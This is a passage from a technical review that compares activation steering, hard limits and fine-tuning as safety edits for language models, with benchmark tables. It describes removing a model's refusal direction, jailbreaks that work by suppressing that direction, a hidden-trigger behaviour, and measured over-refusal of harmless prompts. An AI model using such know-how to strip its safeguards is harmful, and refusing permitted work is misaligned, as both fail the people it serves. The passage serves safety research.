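The overlap is only partial. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the direction for safety refusals and still found refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were, for example, incomplete or impossible to settle. Projecting out a refusal direction is therefore unlikely to make a model answer everything.

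### Testing a safety edit for calibration

The missing test would take few resources. A developer could run the same questions through the edited and unedited models and record both kinds of confidence. With 500 questions and 78% accuracy, the 95% interval for accuracy is about ±3.6 points, so a 17-point gap like the one in the example would be obvious.

Measuring calibration under a hard limit takes more care, because the limit may change only a few answers. Suppose a cap changes a tenth of the answers and makes the model overconfident by 17 percentage points, but only on those. Averaged over all answers, the gap is 1.7 points, which is less than the expected calibration error (ECE) of about 3 points that a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance on 1,000 questions. The developer should therefore measure calibration separately on the answers that the cap changed, and collect enough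 of them for a reliable estimate.

Abstentions can distort the result too. If an edit makes a model decline its hardest questions, accuracy on the remaining ones rises, and an overconfident model will look better calibrated even though its confidence in each answer hasn't changed. Comparing ECE only on questions that the edited and unedited models both answered avoids this, as long as the developer also reports how many questions each model declined.

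## Fine-tuning compared with edits at run time

Fine-tuning can adjust a model's later layers to suit a change in its earlier ones, whereas a run-time edit passes altered activations to layers that were not trained on them. Fine-tuning should therefore do less damage to ordinary use for the same gain in safety, and most direct comparisons with soft steering support this. But few studies compare it with hard limits, and some of fine-tuning's advantage does not come from later layers adapting. Badly designed safety training can also do severe damage, as with one method that cut a model's average benchmark score by nearly half.

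### How a change in weights differs from a change in activations

If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW and so shifts the layer's output by ΔWh. This shift depends on the input, whereas soft steering adds the same vector every time. In the simplest case ΔW = vkᵀ, where the vector v is the direction of the behaviour and the vector k determines which inputs trigger the change. The shift is then (k · h)v. If k · h is 3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, the new weights affect only the harmful requests. A fixed vector with the same average effect on an even mixture of the two would be 1.5v, which is half as strong as it should be on harmful requests and also shifts the output on harmless ones, where no change is needed.

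Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work out how closely a steering vector can imitate a change in weights. If s is the strength of the change, a later activation is

h(s) = h(0) + s × u + r(s),

where u is the rate at which the activation starts to move as s rises from zero. The remainder r(s) is at most proportional to s², so doubling the strength doubles the steering term but can quadruple the error. The rate u also varies from prompt to prompt, and averaging it into a single vector adds a second error. The imitation should be good when the change is small and similar across prompts. Safety edits usually need to be strong and selective.

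*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a similar equivalence for small changes. Its trained edits to activations came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% of the parameters trained. The evaluation mainly covered accuracy on the target tasks, not side effects.

Safety fine-tuning also includes a direct penalty for damage to ordinary answers, which a difference of means lacks. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a typical objective:

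loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

Every trainable layer can help reduce the second term. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful. The penalty protects only the kinds of harmless request in the training data, so a model trained without toxicology questions could still learn to refuse them.

### Steering during training

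*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced preventative steering, which is applied during fine-tuning and stops before the model is put to use. A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the model then doesn't need to move along that direction to fit its data. If the data would raise the projection by 4 and steering already supplies the 4, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it, and the projection returns to its old level when steering stops.

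Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering during training with steering at run time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, using 20 differently worded conversations for each fact. This raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%, but training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model hallucinate more. They therefore increased the strength of each steering method until hallucination on other questions returned to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts was then 37% with run-time steering and 79% with steering during training. Run-time steering also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy, while steering during training largely preserved it.

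The 42-point gap is large, but this task is unusually hard for run-time steering. Chen and Arditi point out that new facts and hallucinated ones are fundamentally similar, since both lie outside what the model originally learned. A vector that suppresses invention would therefore probably suppress recall of the new facts too. Steering during training had the same problem to a lesser degree and scored 14 points lower than plain fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi tested only additions, so a cap or a gate might have preserved more of the new facts.

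*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* found that preventative steering suppressed the trait much less. It fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination, and even the strongest steering left the hallucination score at 70% or above in all three. Its preventative steering changed one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference. Run-time steering lowered the score to below 6%, but in models that had never been trained on the bad data, so the two results are not comparable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest run-time steering against hallucination also reduced the coherence score to 40%.

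Much of the same paper's large fall in compliance with harmful requests may also have come from preventing damage that the hallucination training data would otherwise have caused. Before any steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on that data, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data. The safety tests gave conflicting results. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained on sycophancy data with steering, its score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% on one test, but its compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

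Training can also leave an unwanted trait in place under particular conditions. Inoculation prompting, an alternative to preventative steering, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. The behaviour may return when someone uses the instruction again. Samyani and colleagues, in *Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation*, found that this happened less after preventative steering in most of their settings. But the evidence on general misalignment is thin. As a commenter pointed out, it rests on eight questions, and even without either method the models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time.

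### One threshold as a training loss and as a floor

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* used the same kind of limit in training and at run time. Its authors, Kutsyk and Zieliński, wanted fine-tuned models to describe behaviour they had picked up. Their test case was a Qwen3-14B model that had learned to switch to French whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Pushing its activations towards that behaviour tended to make it speak French instead of reporting that it sometimes did. They therefore also kept the activations close to a direction s for coherent English. In training, they did this with a penalty,

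loss = max(0, τ − cos(h, s)),

which is zero when the similarity is at least τ and grows with the shortfall. At run time, they took a floor on the projection from the same calibration data. The table shows the share of 100 prompts for which at least one of five answers was a clear report in English.

| Method | Prompts with a clear report | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle run-time steering, no floor | 8% | 0% |
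| Strong run-time steering, no floor | 0% | 99.8% |
| Strong run-time steering with the best floor | 2% | 1.8% |
| Training without the penalty | 19% | 0% |
| Training with the penalty | 89% | 2.6% |

The floor almost eliminated the French answers, as intended, but it did not produce the reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński chose its settings from 126 combinations, so a poor choice of limit is unlikely to be the main reason the reports did not appear.

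The penalty clearly helped in training, but the gain was smaller than it appears in the table, where the 89% comes from the best point in a training run and the 19% from a fixed point. At the same point, the figures were 53% and 19%. Multiplying the penalty's weight by five did harm, cutting clear reports from 16.6% to 6.0% of all answers. A threshold in training therefore needs tuning, just as a run-time limit does.

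Unlike steering, training also included practice in continuing sentences that began by admitting to something unusual. Without the ordinary loss on that text, 498 of 500 answers were in French. The experiment therefore shows that the complete training method outperformed the run-time version, but not that the way the threshold was applied caused the difference. It also measured only self-reports in one model, not harm or performance on ordinary tasks.

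### Steering the weights

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger proposed a form of steering that acts on weights. A developer fine-tunes one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights θ:

θ′ = θ + a(θ₊ − θ₋)

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, restricted this edit to the small set of weights that contributed most to refusal, typically under 5% of the total. They compared it with soft steering, with CAST's gated steering and with a less selective weight edit. The aim was to match the methods on refusals of harmful prompts and then compare refusals of harmless ones. These are the refusal rates for edits meant to stop help with crime:

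| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft steering | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| CAST | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
| Less selective weight edit | 86.0% | 15.4% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| Selective weight edit | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

Across six models and five kinds of harm, models refused 22% to 68% of harmless prompts under soft steering and 0.6% to 15.8% after the selective weight edit. Unedited models refused at most 1.4%. In Llama, the edit against crime had little effect on capability. MMLU accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.1%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.2%.

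The comparison favoured the weight edit in two ways. Kasliwal and colleagues trained it separately for each kind of harm, while soft steering used one general refusal direction. They also chose the weight edit's strength with a limit on refusals of harmless prompts, but tuned the other methods only on harmful prompts. CAST, which gates a run-time edit, did about as well as the weight edit in Llama but not in Gemma.

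Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, showed that a weight edit can outperform steering without any training. They convert a steering vector v into a small change to each attention head or feed-forward neuron:

ΔW = λvkᵀ, with k proportional to Wᵀv

With this k, the change depends on how much the component already writes along v for a given input. Components with little average alignment to v get no edit. At equal performance on ordinary tasks, the method beat the best steering baseline by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness.

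No later layer adapted to this edit, so the gain must have come from choosing where to act and on which inputs. A run-time edit whose shift depends on the input, such as AlphaSteer's, can provide some of this selectivity too.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Refusal-feature adversarial training applies a hard edit during fine-tuning to make the later layers adapt, and the trained model then runs without any edit. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that several kinds of jailbreak work largely by lowering the projection onto the refusal direction, so that a harmful request resembles a harmless one. They fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while projecting that direction out about half the time. They recomputed the direction every four steps because training changes the activations.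 The training data also included 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 XSTest examples.

The table shows scores before and after training. MT-Bench uses a judge model to score conversations out of 10. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacking model reworded them, and when the attacker removed the refusal direction.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Reworded attacks | Direction removed |
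|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.9 → 65.2 | 7.24 → 6.98 | 97.2% → 97.6% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9 → 58.2 | 7.02 → 6.94 | 92.4% → 88.4% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.0 → 52.4 | 6.60 → 6.53 | 89.2% → 88.7% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

The last column is the clearest evidence that the models adapted. Removing one direction disabled refusal on most harmful requests before training but rarely afterward, so the models had learned to refuse by other means.

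The loss in performance was small but probably real, since MT-Bench scores fell for all three models. The XSTest result is less reassuring because the training data included prompts from the same test, leaving only 100 for evaluation. Mistral's 4-point drop on XSTest also occurred with plain refusal training, so removing the direction probably did not cause it. The three trained models refused 0, 2 and 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

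Yu and colleagues also ran what may be the closest comparison between a hard edit and fine-tuning. They took the original models, without the training, and clamped the activation along the refusal direction to its average value for harmful requests. This made attacks succeed much less often. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and MT-Bench scores changed by −0.17, −0.05 and +0.14. These changes were close to those from the training. The clamped models scored higher than the trained ones on MT-Bench in all three cases, but slightly lower on MMLU for Mistral and Gemma. The earlier comparison between feature clamps and RMU was also fairly close.

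But clamping to the harmful average makes every request look harmful along that direction, so the obvious risk is that the model will refuse harmless requests. The evaluation of the clamp did not include XSTest, which tests for this. It is also surprising that MT-Bench scores held up. The results label the edit "RFA", the paper's abbreviation for setting the direction to its *harmless* average, so there is some doubt about which edit produced the scores.

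### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) popularised the term "safety tax" for the capability that models lose through safety training. According to its subtitle, safety alignment makes large reasoning models "less reasonable". These models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so safety training has a lot to disrupt.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a later reply, suggests that basic refusal needs very little training. Fine-tuning three models on only ten examples improved their safety substantially, in some cases to the level achieved with 1,000 examples. But the ten examples were all harmful requests with the same template answer, and the models learned to repeat the template and refuse harmless requests too. Less training may reduce the loss of reasoning ability, but it can increase over-refusal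 if the examples are all of one kind.

In ordinary chat models, how much general ability is lost to safety training depends heavily on the training method. *SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) compares several methods on seven tests of harmful requests and five of general ability. Two of the competing methods, BFPO and DPO-Mix, train on preferences between answers, and DPO-Mix uses equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data. Another, W-DOOR, is a dual-objective method.

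| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful answers | Qwen2.5 7B, general ability | Llama 3 8B, harmful answers | Llama 3 8B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.6% | 68.9 | 3.8% | 63.6 |
| *SafeSteer* | 1.5% | 69.2 | 3.5% | 63.2 |
| BFPO | 3.8% | 69.5 | 2.5% | 63.0 |
| DPO-Mix | 8.9% | 61.4 | 15.8% | 61.2 |
| W-DOOR | 8.9% | 54.2 | 3.7% | 37.8 |

W-DOOR reduced Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 66% to 1%, which is as bad as the worst feature clamps. DPO-Mix made both models less safe and less capable, while BFPO caused almost no loss. The losses vary so much between training methods that none is typical of fine-tuning as a whole.

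*SafeSteer* shows that training can get a useful safety effect from an edit that would be unusable at run time. The edit adds a refusal vector at every token, producing a "teacher" that refuses everything, including harmless requests. The original model is then trained on 100 harmful prompts to match the teacher's probabilities, but only for 50 tokens associated with refusal, such as those in "illegal" and "unethical". Matching the whole vocabulary instead lowered average scores in maths and programming by 0.4 to 3.9 points across four models.

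The remaining loss in performance may be larger than the averages suggest. Win rates on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow general instructions, fell by 0.9 to 2.0 points in all four models. None of the twelve tests measures over-refusal, which matters because the method's teacher refuses everything. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that safety-tuned models tend to over-refuse in security work such as system hardening and malware analysis.

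### Reversibility and computing cost

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists reversibility as one of the main advantages of steering. A developer can switch a run-time edit off for one user, or halfway through an answer. Undoing fine-tuning means restoring a saved copy of the weights or detaching a LoRA adapter. This is easy unless the model has since been trained further, in which case restoring the old copy also discards the later training.

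Further training can undo an edit even if it is built into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) removed refusal from models and then trained them further. About 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning largely restored refusal, even though only an estimated 0.1% of the training answers were explicit refusals. An edit that shortened answers mostly survived. Reinforcement learning from human feedback preserved both edits. A developer should therefore retest a safety edit after any further training, and also recalibrate run-time limits, because training can change the activations they act on.

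A run-time edit takes very little computation. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a cap at one layer takes about 16,000 operations per token, while an 8B model takes about 16 billion. Running the full encoder of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features would add about 3%. The engineering is a larger burden, since *Steer2Edit* points out that optimised software for running models is usually built for a fixed computation. Fine-tuning requires extra computation in advance but adds none at run time. Yu and colleagues' method needed 1.5 forward passes for every one in ordinary refusal training, compared with more than 2,500 for a method that searches for new attacks as it trains. *On representation steering* argues that researchers should compare steering with prompting and light fine-tuning on such overhead as well as on performance.

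### Why frontier models' refusal rates are a poor comparison

Companies publish refusal rates for their trained frontier models in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. These rates are not directly comparable with those for edited open models, because the choice of test alone can change the result more than tenfold. Unedited Llama 3.1 8B refused 1.2% of Kasliwal and colleagues' harmless prompts, about 3% of the harmless neighbours in *PatchBench*, 8% of safe XSTest prompts and 16% of PHTest prompts. A frontier model that refused 1% of its developer's own harmless prompts could therefore be more or less cautious than an edited 8B model that refused 5% of safe XSTest prompts.

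A system card also reports the refusal rate of a finished product, whereas measuring the harm from an edit means comparing the same model with and without it. That rate reflects all of the product's training, and perhaps a system prompt and separate safety filters. Without a version that had everything except the safety training, nobody can tell how many of the refusals that training caused.

Model size also matters, since Kozlowski and Boutyline found that both the intended effect and the spillover of steering were weaker in the larger of their Llama models. Most of the edits in these experiments ran on models with 2 to 70 billion weights. A cap on a frontier model could impair ordinary use less than in the published tests, or a developer might need a much stronger edit to get the same benefit. To find out, a developer would have to apply the cap and the fine-tuning separately to the same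 model and compare them at equal harm reduction.

| | Soft steering | Hard limits | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign cost | Often substantial at useful strengths, especially in long answers; severe over-refusal when a refusal vector runs on every request | Little measured loss from caps and floors; large losses from strong feature clamps on every input; gates help but misfire near harmful subjects | Under one point with the best methods, nearly half the average score with the worst; over-refusal depends on the harmless examples in training |
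| Reversibility | Immediate, even within an answer | Immediate, even within an answer | Requires saved weights or a removable adapter; harder after further training |
| Computing cost | Negligible arithmetic on every token, plus engineering | The same for caps and floors; more for a full sparse autoencoder or a separate classifier | Training in advance, then nothing extra |
| Strength of evidence | Good: many models and behaviours, some tests with frozen settings | Limited: few models, small capability tests, almost nothing on calibration | Good on standard benchmarks; weaker on over-refusal, and few direct comparisons with hard limits |
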